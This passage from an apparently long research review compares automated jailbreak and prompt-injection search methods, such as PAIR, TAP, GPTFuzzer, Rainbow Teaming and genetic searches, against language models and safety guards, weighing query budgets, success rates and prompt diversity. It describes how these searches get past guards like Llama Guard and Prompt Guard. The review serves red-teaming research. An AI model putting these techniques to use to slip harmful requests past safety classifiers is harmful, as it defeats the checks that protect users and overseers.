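A provider could remove this signal by giving the same refusal at every stage, which would make the attack harder but might not stop it. In a second version, McKenzie and colleagues developed the prompts on a substitute system to which they had full access, then used them on the real target without any feedback, and succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests.

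### The same attack against different guards

Li and colleagues also held the attack constant, but they compared a wider range of systems. They tested Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard 2, five general-purpose models acting as judges, and Jev, a product from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for questions the developer has set in advance. They fixed the version of every system and counted an attack as successful only on texts the system had flagged beforehand, which excludes those it had already missed.

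No system was the most robust on every task. Llama Guard 3, which isn't a specialist phishing detector, caught only about half of the phishing e-mails, and one added sentence made it miss 62% of those it had caught. The same sentence had no effect on Jev. In a different task, detecting hidden instructions, it raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate from 66% to 100%.

With the most effective alteration, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the harmful requests it had previously blocked, compared with 9% for Jev. But the altered messages asked for less harmful information than the originals, so passing them isn't necessarily a mistake, as Li and colleagues point out. The study didn't collect a language model's replies to the altered messages, which would have shown whether the harmful request had survived.

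The researchers also ran a small search on the 50 blocked requests closest to each system's threshold. The search was limited to eight queries per request and kept any change that brought the system closer to allowing the request. They ran it once with the system's probabilities as feedback and once with only its decisions.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged, no attack | 27% | 15% |
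| Search succeeds, with probabilities | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Search succeeds, with decisions only | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

Using probabilities didn't increase the number of successes, though on Jev it reduced the median number of queries in a successful search from six to four. The limit of eight queries left little time to benefit from small improvements, so this result is weak evidence about longer searches.

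The comparison between the two systems is also uncertain. Li and colleagues say the difference between 5 and 11 successes could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between 4 and 14, but the search chose its changes from a list drawn mostly from attacks on language-model judges, and that choice favours Jev. GPT-6 Astra also changed its decision on 7.5% of repeated, unaltered texts, compared with 1.0% for Jev, so extra queries were more likely to get a request past it at random.

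In one of the study's early runs, failed translations made Jev seem far more robust than the other judges, with an attack success rate of 8% compared with 23–38%. The language model used to translate harmful requests into Chinese had silently refused 43% of them. The difference disappeared once every request had a proper translation. A search whose mutator model refuses some requests, as ToxSearch's did, could have the same problem.

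*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports that a score-guided search still got past a specially trained guard on 47 of 50 test items.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The studies gave their attacks very different budgets. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per case and Li and colleagues allowed eight, while Nahin and colleagues sent finished prompts to the guards without further search. *WARD* (2026), a paper on protecting web agents from hidden instructions, tested existing guards at several budgets and found that attacks succeeded substantially more often as the number of attempts grew. The ranking of two guards could therefore change as the budget rises.

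Reports also often identify the guard too vaguely for others to repeat the test. Unit 42, for example, didn't identify the filter it tested. Even a product name isn't always enough, because a hosted service can change without notice and open guards come in several sizes. In Li and colleagues' test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 64% of hidden instructions and the smaller one 11%, at nearly the same false-positive rate.

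Reports of these searches rarely give false-positive rates alongside success rates, although false-positive rates help to show whether a guard is robust or merely strict. Jev resisted most attacks on harmful requests but also flagged harmless ones most often. *TRACE*, which reports both kinds of error for 18 guards, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe texts much more often than they missed unsafe ones. ShieldGemma's good result in McKenzie and colleagues' tests might have reflected only this tendency if they had used each guard's default threshold. They matched the guards' refusal rates instead, which makes that explanation much less likely, but they did so for fixed attacks and a staged one, not for an evolutionary search.

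## How many queries does evolutionary search need, compared with rewriting by an attacker model?

Papers on both approaches often report about 20 target queries per request, but these figures are hard to compare because the papers count different things. A search for reusable templates also makes most of its queries in advance, while rewriting needs new queries for every request, so which method needs fewer depends on how many requests a tester has.

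### One line of rewriting or a pruned tree

PAIR and TAP both date from 2023. PAIR follows a single line of refinement. An attacker model writes a prompt for the request, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker model then receives its own prompt, the response and the score, and writes another prompt. The loop ends when the judge records a success or the budget runs out. Testers can run several lines side by side, but no line uses results from the others. PAIR's query count appears in the title of its paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

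TAP searches a tree of prompts rather than a single chain of revisions. The attacker model writes several new versions of each prompt, and a judge model removes any that no longer match the request. The target answers the remaining prompts, the judge scores the responses, and the attacker model rewrites only the best few prompts in the next round. Like an evolutionary search, TAP selects among candidates, but it has no crossover, and the attacker model writes every version from feedback.

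Suppose TAP writes two versions of each prompt, keeps the best two, and runs for three rounds. It writes two prompts in the first round and four in each of the others, for a total of ten, while a single line of rewrites would need three over the same number of rounds. If the relevance check removes two prompts in each of the last two rounds, the target receives only six queries. The attacker model still writes all ten prompts and the judge model checks each for relevance, so pruning reduces queries to the target but requires calls to other models.

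### What the reported counts include

*Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reran PAIR on newer models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used TAP against AI agents. The table lists both papers' figures alongside those for GPTFuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM and AutoDAN.

| Method | Target | Judge | Budget | Average queries | One query is |
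|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B | HarmBench's classifier | 8 million tokens per request | 18.4 per request | A prompt sent to the target, including retries |
| TAP | An agent that runs on Qwen3-4B | A program that checks the agent's actions | At most 57 prompts per test case | – | A complete run of the agent |
| GPTFuzzer, one request at a time | Llama-2-7B-Chat | RoBERTa classifier | 500 per request | 22 to 359 per request | A prompt sent to the target |
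| GPTFuzzer, 100 requests together | Llama-2-7B-Chat | RoBERTa classifier | 50,000 in all | 500 per request | A prompt sent to the target |
| TurboFuzzLLM | GPT-4o | HarmBench's classifier | 4,000 for 200 requests | 20.3 per solved request | A prompt sent to the target |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | Keyword rule, then a language model | Candidates × generations, for each request | – | The scoring of one candidate |

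TAP can write at most 57 prompts (3 + 9 + 15 + 15 + 15), because it makes three versions of each prompt, keeps up to five prompts per round and runs for five rounds. AutoDAN has no comparable figure, because it ranks candidates by token probabilities inside a downloaded model, not by the target's responses.

The average query counts for PAIR and TurboFuzzLLM are similar but have different denominators. PAIR's average of 18.4 covers all requests, including the 31.5% it failed on. Dividing its total queries by its successes alone gives about 27. TurboFuzzLLM's average already counts only solved requests.

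On GPT-4o, the number of queries per solved request also does little more than restate the success rate. The search used nearly all of its 4,000-query budget and solved 98% of 200 requests, which works out to about 20 queries per solved request. If it had solved half of them, the figure would have been 40. GPTFuzzer's figure of 73, from the same test by Goel and colleagues, likewise reflects its 28% success rate.

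Query counts are more informative when both programs finish early. TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer both solved every request on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 7B. TurboFuzzLLM needed 2.8 queries per request on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with GPTFuzzer's 3.1, and 6.9 on Gemma 7B, compared with 13.1. Its advantage was therefore slight on the easier target and about twofold on the harder one.

A search that stops before solving the hardest requests will also appear to need fewer queries on average. Against an early version of GPT-4, TurboFuzzLLM solved the first 160 of 200 requests with 4,000 queries, or 25 each. The last 40 took about 4,000 more, or about 100 each.

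### Spreading the cost over many requests

Let S be the number of queries that a template search uses, q the number needed to reuse its templates on one request, and r the number that rewriting needs for one request. For n requests, the template search costs S + qn queries and rewriting costs rn. The two are equal when

n = S / (r − q)

With the invented figures S = 2,000, q = 5 and r = 25, the search and rewriting need the same number of queries at 100 requests. For 50 requests, the search would need 2,250 queries and rewriting 1,250. For 500 requests, the search would need 4,500 and rewriting 12,500.

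GPTFuzzer's lowest average excludes the queries used to choose its starting templates. On 46 hard requests, it needed an average of 22 queries per request when it started from the five best human-written templates, and 178 when it started from all 77. Its developers had found the five best by trying all 77 templates on 100 requests, which took 7,700 queries. Starting from the five best saves about 155 queries per request, so it takes about 50 requests to make up for those 7,700 queries, slightly more than the 46 in the experiment.

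A template rarely works on every new request. Suppose it works on a share h of them, and the tester uses rewriting for the rest. Each request then takes q + (1 − h)r queries on average, so the template saves hr − q queries per request instead of r − q. In the invented example, the break-even point rises from 100 requests to 160 if h is 70%. If h is 20%, the template saves no queries and the search never breaks even.

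Goel and colleagues tested the templates that TurboFuzzLLM had found on the 200 HarmBench requests on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, without further search. The best template alone succeeded on 69% to 91% of the new requests, depending on the target, and the best five together succeeded on at least 92%. On GPT-4o, a tester who tried the five in order and stopped at the first success would need about two queries per new request.

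The formula also treats the search as pure overhead, which is too pessimistic for a program like TurboFuzzLLM. Its 4,000 queries produced the templates and also solved nearly all of the original 200 requests. That is about 20 queries per request, roughly the same as the figure for rewriting in PAIR's title.

However, a template is a fixed text that a provider can learn to recognise. If the provider blocks it after 60 requests, the search in the invented example never breaks even, and the tester has to repeat it, using another S queries. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each request, so blocking one text affects them less.

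A search can also look for a reusable procedure instead of a reusable text. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write whole red-teaming programs and added the most successful program of each generation to the examples for the next. They evolved the programs against small open models and then ran them unchanged on other models, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. Reuse saves fewer queries here than with templates, because the evolved program makes repeated attempts at every request. When Xing and colleagues reran the method, it needed 11.5 target queries per request on Llama 3.1 70B.

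### Costs that target queries leave out

GPTFuzzer, a template fuzzer, needed about 500 usable mutations for a run of 50,000 queries, which produced 50,000 responses to be judged. Twenty rounds of PAIR, a rewriting loop, on each of 100 requests would take 2,000 calls each to the target, the attacker model and the judge. In this comparison, GPTFuzzer makes 25 times as many target queries, while PAIR makes about four times as many calls to the model that writes the prompts.

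The judge's speed therefore matters most for the fuzzer. At the speeds in GPTFuzzer's validation test, judging 50,000 responses one after another would take about 20 minutes with its small classifier and about 47 hours with GPT-4.

Mutator calls don't always produce a usable candidate. In ToxSearch, about 40% of paraphrases were unusable, so each usable one took about 1.7 calls. Discarded runs also add queries, and they are easier to overlook. A team that runs a search five times and reports only the best run has used five times the stated number of queries, as has a team that tries four versions of a method before settling on the fifth. GPTFuzzer reports that developing the program and running the experiments used more than 300 million ChatGPT tokens, which none of its query counts reflect.

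When the target is an agent, running it can use more tokens than any other part of the search, because each query is a complete run in which the model may read several documents and call several tools. He et al. measured about 13,000 tokens for an ordinary task in a simulated Slack workspace and about 42,000 for a travel booking, both with an undefended agent based on Qwen3-4B. At those rates, a 200-query search would use 2.6 to 8.3 million target tokens per test case.

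### How much does selection add to random variation?

The simplest search baseline is Best-of-N, which tries up to N random variations of a request, such as changes to spelling or capitalization. It needs no mutator model. The attempts don't depend on each other, so a tester can send them all at once, whereas PAIR needs each response before it can write the next prompt.

If each version succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

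1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1%, this gives 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the success rate over a whole set rises more slowly. If p is 10% for half of the requests and 0.1% for the other half, then after 100 attempts Best-of-N succeeds on nearly all of the easy half but only about 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. After 1,000 attempts, the overall rate is 82%.

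Selection can help with the hard half if children of a near miss succeed more often than children of the original request. Suppose a random version works once in 100 attempts, while a child of a near miss works once in 20. If the search finds a near miss after 20 queries, it needs 40 in total on average, compared with 100 for Best-of-N. If finding the near miss takes 90 queries, the average total is 110, which is more than Best-of-N needs. Whether selection saves queries therefore depends on how well the feedback identifies near misses.

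The published ablations suggest that better selection methods give a clear but moderate benefit. With the same budget, choosing seeds by reward instead of at random raised the success rate of GPTFuzzer's best five templates by 32 percentage points. In the ablation by Goel and colleagues, replacing TurboFuzzLLM's two learned selection methods with older ones increased the number of queries per solved request from 20 to 26. Removing the new mutations increased it to 37, and removing the early exit, which abandons failing templates, increased it to 66.

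These experiments don't measure the full value of selection, because none of them removes it entirely. Even when GPTFuzzer chose seeds at random, it added only successful templates to its pool, so it kept building on its successes. A direct test would give Best-of-N the same mutations and the same number of queries as the search. It would also need a careful judge, because false successes add up over many attempts.

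### HarmBench compares success, not cost

HarmBench gave researchers a shared set of requests and a shared classifier in 2024. The table shows success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Goel and colleagues reprint these rates beside their own results for TurboFuzzLLM. R2D2 is a model that HarmBench's developers trained to resist GCG.

| Target | Unchanged request | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | TurboFuzzLLM |
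|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 1.0% | 57.5% | 76.5% | 10.5% | 99.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.0% | 41.0% | 46.7% | – | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 38.5% | 43.7% | – | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 39.0% | 41.7% | – | 97.0% |

On Zephyr, sending the request unchanged worked better than PAIR, probably because the rewritten prompts sometimes asked for something milder than the original, which the judge would correctly count as a failure. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAIR's success rate was only six points higher than that of a single plain query. Rewriting helped far more on R2D2 and the two GPT-4 models, which refused most plain requests.

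The ranking of evolution (AutoDAN) and rewriting (PAIR) also reverses between the two open models. AutoDAN led by more than 27 points on Zephyr but trailed by 47 on R2D2. TAP did better than PAIR on every target, but it can also send many more prompts.

TurboFuzzLLM's 4,000 queries amount to 20 per request, which is low by the standards of PAIR and TAP. However, the table is weak evidence about efficiency because it gives the older methods' success rates without their query budgets, and TurboFuzzLLM's results come from a later experiment by its own developers.

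HarmBench's results also suggest that finished prompts can be reused, not just templates. A transfer version of TAP develops prompts on one model and then sends them to another. It succeeded on 66.8% of requests against GPT-4 and 81.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, far more than when TAP worked on those models directly. Each prompt fits only the request it was written for, but a tester who runs the same requests on each new model could reuse it.

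### Six adaptive attacks on the same cases

A June 2026 paper by He and colleagues provides the closest comparison between an evolutionary search and TAP against guards. It proposes a defence for AI agents and tests it, along with seven older defences, against six adaptive attacks. For each model, the researchers ran every attack on the same 40 AgentDojo cases, chosen from those in which at least one fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended agent.

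The table shows success rates for the Qwen3-4B agent, without a defence and with two guards that look for injected instructions. AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and Strategy evolves a small population of rewriting strategies.

| Attack | Budget per case | No defence | PromptGuard | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 200 queries | 57.5% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
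| TAP | At most 57 prompts | 25.0% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| Strategy | 3 generations | 32.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| AutoInject | 260 queries | 35.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% |
| RL-Hammer | 80 queries | 17.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| PISmith | 80 queries | 25.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The genetic search had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all 18 combinations of two models and nine conditions (eight defences and no defence). Against PIGuard, it led AutoInject by five percentage points, which is two of the 40 cases and could be due to chance. Its lead over TAP was much larger.

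The unequal budgets could still explain most of that lead. A tester with 200 queries could run TAP three times on each case. If the three runs succeeded or failed independently, TAP would reach 58% without a defence, 53% against PromptGuard and 69% against PIGuard, about matching or beating the genetic search. The real figures would be lower, because TAP will often fail again on a case where it has failed once. On the agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP would trail the genetic search against both guards even under this generous assumption. It would reach 21% against PromptGuard and 27% against PIGuard, compared with 25% and 35% for the genetic search.

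AutoInject did worse than the genetic search in 17 of the 18 combinations despite having 60 more queries, so query budget alone doesn't explain the results. AutoInject had to use its queries to train a small attacker model, while the genetic search could start at once with a model that already followed instructions.

The genetic search is modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, so its mutator model, like TAP's attacker model, receives feedback on earlier attempts. The comparison with TAP is therefore between two ways of organising feedback-driven rewriting, not between rewriting and mutation without feedback.

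No published test seems to compare evolutionary search with PAIR or TAP at the same number of queries against a harmful-content guard such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. Query counts from attacks on language models are a poor substitute, because a guard returns a label or a score, while a language model returns a whole response that an attacker model can read for clues. The lack of that text may hurt rewriting more than evolutionary search.

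### A common token budget

Xing and colleagues limited every method to 8 million tokens per run, including tokens used by the target, the judge and all the models that planned or wrote prompts. They ran 159 HarmBench requests three times each. The table shows the results on Llama 3.1 70B, with Mixtral 8x7B writing the prompts. EvoSynth evolves attack programs. L2C, Xing and colleagues' own method, uses a trained model to reorganise a team of agents during the attack. Token figures are in millions.

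| Method | Success | Target queries | Tokens per run | Target's share of those tokens | Tokens for development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 18.4 | 2.45 | 0.18 | 0 |
| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 10.8 | 5.20 | 0.13 | 15,200 |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 11.5 | 5.60 | 0.14 | 18,500 |
| L2C | 84.5% | 7.6 | 3.35 | 0.11 | 12,400 |

The two evolved systems made about 40% fewer target queries than PAIR but used more than twice as many tokens, because they did more work to prepare each prompt. The same pattern held with two other prompt-writing models and with GPT-5.4 as the target. The target accounted for 7% of PAIR's tokens and less than 3% of the evolved systems' tokens, so the number of target queries is a poor measure of total token use.

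PAIR did not reach a 75% success rate at any budget tested, while EvoSynth reached it at an average of 3.4 million tokens and AgenticRed at 3.65 million. At the full budget, EvoSynth used 2.75 million more tokens per run than PAIR and succeeded 14.6 percentage points more often, or about 19 million extra tokens for each additional success. PAIR used an average of 3.6 million tokens per success.

The methods had the same token limit, but PAIR often failed without using all of it. PAIR failed in 31.5% of its runs, and only a tenth of its runs used more than 5.4 million tokens. So more than a fifth of its runs failed with at least 2.6 million tokens left. Restarting PAIR in those cases might have narrowed the gap.

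The absolute figures for PAIR also look odd, because they imply about 117,000 tokens of prompt writing per query to the target, which is a lot for a method that writes one prompt at a time. PAIR's token total may depend heavily on how the researchers implemented it, and they had a competing method to promote. The success rates are more reliable, because a second judge not used in the attacks ranked the four methods in the same order.

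Including development tokens changes the comparison most. EvoSynth's 15.2 billion development tokens, spread over the 477 runs in this comparison, add about 32 million tokens to each run, six times what the run itself used. PAIR needed no development. Xing and colleagues give a break-even formula of the same form as the one for templates, with tokens in place of queries. By that formula, L2C would need about 10,900 runs before its total token use, including development, fell to that of AutoDAN-Turbo, a rewriting method that stores successful strategies and used fewer tokens in development. L2C's total would never fall to PAIR's, because PAIR also uses fewer tokens per run.

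## Which approach finds a wider variety of failures?

An attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack works, so a search can reach 100% with one template. If the developer fixes the fault behind that template, the rate may fall to zero while other faults remain undiscovered. To find those faults, a tester needs a search that looks for variety and a way to measure it.

### Why a single score leads to copies

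An evolutionary search that ranks candidates by one number tends to fill its population with variants of an early success. Suppose one of ten prompts has a fitness of 0.9, the other nine have 0.5, and near-copies of the best prompt also score 0.9. If prompts produce children in proportion to their fitness, the ratio of the best prompt and its descendants to the rest of the population grows 1.8 times (0.9 / 0.5) each generation. Their share of the population rises from 10% to about 54% after four generations and about 92% after eight.

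Mutation prevents this only if it produces different prompts that score as well as the copies. A small change to a successful prompt usually keeps most of what made it work, while a large change often loses it. In early versions of ToxSearch, for example, the population soon filled with questions on one topic.

### Four measures of variety

Self-BLEU measures word overlap within a set of texts. It calculates what fraction of each text's words and short phrases also occur in the other texts, then averages the results. A score of 0 means no overlap, and a score near 1 means the texts share almost all their wording.

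Embedding distance compares meanings. For two texts with the embeddings u and v, it is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. A larger average distance indicates a more varied set.

The other two measures need an archive with a cell for each kind of prompt. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt. The quality-diversity score (QD-Score) adds up the fitness of the best prompt in each filled cell, so it rises when a search fills more cells or improves the prompts in them.

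These measures can disagree. The table compares two sets of questions, using a single-word version of Self-BLEU and an archive with one cell each for football, tennis and hockey.

| Set | Questions | Self-BLEU | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Who won the football match? Which soccer team came out on top? What club took all three points? | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| B | Who won the football match? Who won the tennis match? Who won the hockey match? | 0.8 | 3 of 3 |

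Set A is more varied when measured by word overlap, but set B is more varied when measured by coverage. Set B would probably also score higher on embedding distance, because a good embedding model places paraphrases close together.

Coverage and QD-Score can also rank archives differently. An archive with three prompts that each score 0.9 has a QD-Score of 2.7, while one with six prompts that each score 0.3 has twice the coverage but a QD-Score of 1.8. Coverage can be especially misleading when a cell counts as filled even if its prompt fails, as in Wang and colleagues' definition.

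### MAP-Elites on a 3-by-3 grid

Most of this work is based on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It divides the archive into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell.

Suppose a tester wants trivia questions that a toy quiz program gets wrong. The grid has three topics and three question lengths, and a question's fitness is the share of wrong answers over many tries. The archive starts with a short sport question (fitness 0.5), a medium-length history question (0.2) and a long science question (0.3).

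1. The program picks the short sport question at random and lengthens it. The new question scores only 0.4, but the cell for medium-length sport questions is empty, so the program stores it.
2. It picks the new question and changes its topic to history. The result scores 0.6 and replaces the history question that scored 0.2.
3. It turns that history question into a short sport question, which scores 0.45. The cell already holds a question with 0.5, so the program discards the new one.
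4. It shortens the history question. The result scores 0.7 and goes into an empty cell.

The archive now looks like this:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| History | 0.7 | 0.6 | – |
| Science | – | – | 0.3 |

Coverage has risen from 3 to 5 of the 9 cells, and the QD-Score from 1.0 to 2.5. If the program had kept only the best three questions, it would have ended up with two about history, one about sport and none about science.

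The question stored in step 1 scored lower than its parent, but it led to both of the best questions. Researchers call such candidates stepping stones. A grid protects them because each candidate competes only with others of the same kind.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that produce unsafe responses. Its grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, such as role play.

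In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell to aim for. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer in the cell.

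The judge was also Llama 2 70B. The search used a score for each cell from a guard model, Llama Guard, to target cells with weak prompts. Llama Guard's labels were also one of two measures of final success, alongside GPT-4's.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose paired comparisons over guard scores for the archive because scores have a maximum. Once a cell's prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher. They also thought comparisons were less open to reward hacking. On 100 prompts and responses, two people agreed 83% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%.

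After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models are now old. The grid's categories also overlap, so one trick can fill many cells, and the figures don't mean that the search found more than 90 separate faults in each model. The researchers tested this by removing the similarity filter. The table includes the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a file-compression program can make the set of prompts, and is higher for repetitive text.

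| | Success | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

The filter discarded about 24% of new prompts and lowered success by seven points, but it roughly halved the overlap. Without it, a chart of filled cells would have looked better, but the archive would have contained much more repetition.

Building on earlier prompts didn't in itself reduce variety. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the trivia search against Llama 2 7B and compared it with a program that wrote every question from scratch. The search filled 97% of the archive's cells, and the other program filled 90%. The search's questions also overlapped less, with a Self-BLEU of 0.50 versus 0.60 (lower means more varied). Apparently, a language model repeats itself more when it starts from scratch each time than when it has to change an existing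 question. The team also tested the archive as training data by fine-tuning a model on its prompts.

### Ruby Teaming, Ferret and RainbowPlus

Three successors changed what the search stores. Ruby Teaming, from 2024, adds a memory of earlier successes as a third dimension of the archive. Wang and colleagues ran it and Rainbow Teaming on a common grid of 154 cells. Ruby Teaming covered more of the grid on all three target models: 58% compared with 40% on Llama 3.1 8B, 82% compared with 66% on Gemma 2 9B, and 54% compared with 46% on Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen difference is unreliable because Ruby Teaming's coverage there had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

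Ferret, also from 2024, still keeps one prompt per cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) describes both Ferret and Ruby Teaming as incremental improvements in efficiency and diversity.

RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold. It replaces Rainbow Teaming's paired comparisons with a guard score, the probability that Llama-Guard-3-1B assigns to "unsafe" for the target's response. This allows it to score many candidates at once, but the guard score has a maximum, a limit that the paired comparisons avoided.

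Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming collected 100. Most of this difference comes from the storage rule, since Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt in each of its 100 cells. The paper reports similar variety for both programs, with a score (1 minus Self-BLEU) of about 0.84 for RainbowPlus. But Dang and colleagues calculated this score on a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, because Self-BLEU takes too long on large sets. The variety of the full 10,418 is unknown, and many could be near-copies of others in the same cell.

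The same one-per-cell version had a success rate of 95.6% against Ministral on one set of requests, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a larger guard from the same family, measured success. If the two guards make similar mistakes, the search could have exploited errors that the larger guard also made.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning trains a model to write prompts that earn a high reward. In its basic form, the reward for a prompt depends only on that prompt, so the hundredth copy earns as much as the first. If prompt A succeeds 90% of the time and prompt B 80%, a model that always writes A earns 0.90 on average, while one that alternates between them earns 0.85. Training therefore favours repetition. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which slows the loss of variety but doesn't directly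 reward new kinds of prompts.

GFlowNets are another training method, meant to make the attacker write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, it would write A 53% of the time and B 47%.

Wang and colleagues compared both methods with their own, QDRT. The table gives coverage followed by QD-Score, which has a maximum of 154. The reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned attacker.

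| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
| Fine-tuned attacker | 60%, 52.2 | 69%, 51.9 | 73%, 80.0 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, raised the QD-Score on every target but lowered coverage by 11 points on Gemma and by 2 and 5 points on the others. The attacker became more effective, but with fewer kinds of prompt. GFlowNets raised both measures, so training doesn't always reduce variety.

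QDRT trains four attackers and gives each a share of the attack styles. At regular intervals, it reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker produces most often. The training program tells the attacker which risk category and style to aim for, and calculates the reward from three probabilities:

reward = P(intended category) · P(intended style) · P(unsafe)

If the judges give scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is their product, 0.36. A harmful response in the wrong category or a prompt in the wrong style gets a low reward, so an attacker can't satisfy every instruction with the same prompt. A store of past prompts, organised by cell, supplies varied examples for further training.

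Almost all of QDRT's advantage on Llama comes from filling more cells. Dividing the QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.69 for QDRT, 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for REINFORCE. The prompts in its extra cells are about as strong as the rest. On Gemma, QDRT's average is lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.67 and 0.72 for the other two.

A single measure can mislead. On Gemma, Ruby Teaming filled more cells than GFlowNets but with weaker prompts, so it had higher coverage and a lower QD-Score.

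QDRT has an advantage in this comparison because its reward uses the same kinds of judgement as the final measures. To check for this, the researchers had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the attack styles. QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10% but remained the highest. But Llama Guard 3 still supplied the risk categories and unsafe scores, so the check wouldn't reveal prompts that exploit that guard's mistakes.

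The table is also only weak evidence that trained attackers beat prompt searches. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from the original prompts, which covered 11% to 13% of the grid, while the trained attackers learned from a larger set that covered 32% to 37%.

### Evolving strategies and forming species

A search can change the strategy behind prompts instead of their wording. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) describes each candidate by a list of choices, including a strategy and a text encoding. Mutation replaces one choice, and a program assembles the prompt. Testers can read the resulting archive easily because every cell has a meaningful label.

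The grid had six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges, but the search filled only 36 of the 216 cells (17%). Some of the others may have been impossible to fill. The program used fixed templates and one placeholder request, so strategy and encoding probably determined most of a prompt's length. The 17% figure may therefore understate how much of the reachable space the search explored.

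The study is weaker evidence about the target models. Its judge looked for common refusal phrases, and the placeholder didn't specify a harm, so it was unclear what compliance meant. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, no cell scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous response. Mitra attributes this to the model's soft style of refusal, which gave the search nothing to improve on. A more sensitive judge might have found differences between the responses.

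A search can also group similar prompts as it runs, without a fixed grid. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, call these groups species. Their program usually picks parents from within a species and stops breeding from species that no longer improve. This is meant to keep one successful species from dominating the population.

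The researchers compared two definitions of similarity, one based on embeddings and one based on a model that estimates whether one text implies another. They combined each with two ways of forming groups. In one, every prompt must be close to the group's best member. In the other, a prompt can join if it is close to any well-connected member, so groups can grow by chains. "Football tickets" resembles "concert tickets", which resembles "concert pianos", so a chain can place football and pianos in the same group.

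This happened often with the implication model. In a test on 3,139 stored prompts, 80.6% of the prompts it grouped by chains were in a species mainly about something else, compared with 1.7% with embeddings and chains.

Each of the four versions then ran ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts per run. OpenAI's moderation service provided the fitness score. The table shows medians, and the fitness figure is the average score of the 50 best prompts in a run.

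| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Around the best member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | By chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Around the best member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | By chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary evolutionary search | None | – | 0.60 |

The two versions that grouped by chains had the highest fitness, but the differences between grouping methods could be due to chance. The number of species was a poor measure of variety, since the version with 89 species didn't consistently have more varied top prompts than versions with fewer. In every version, the top prompts grew more alike as the search went on.

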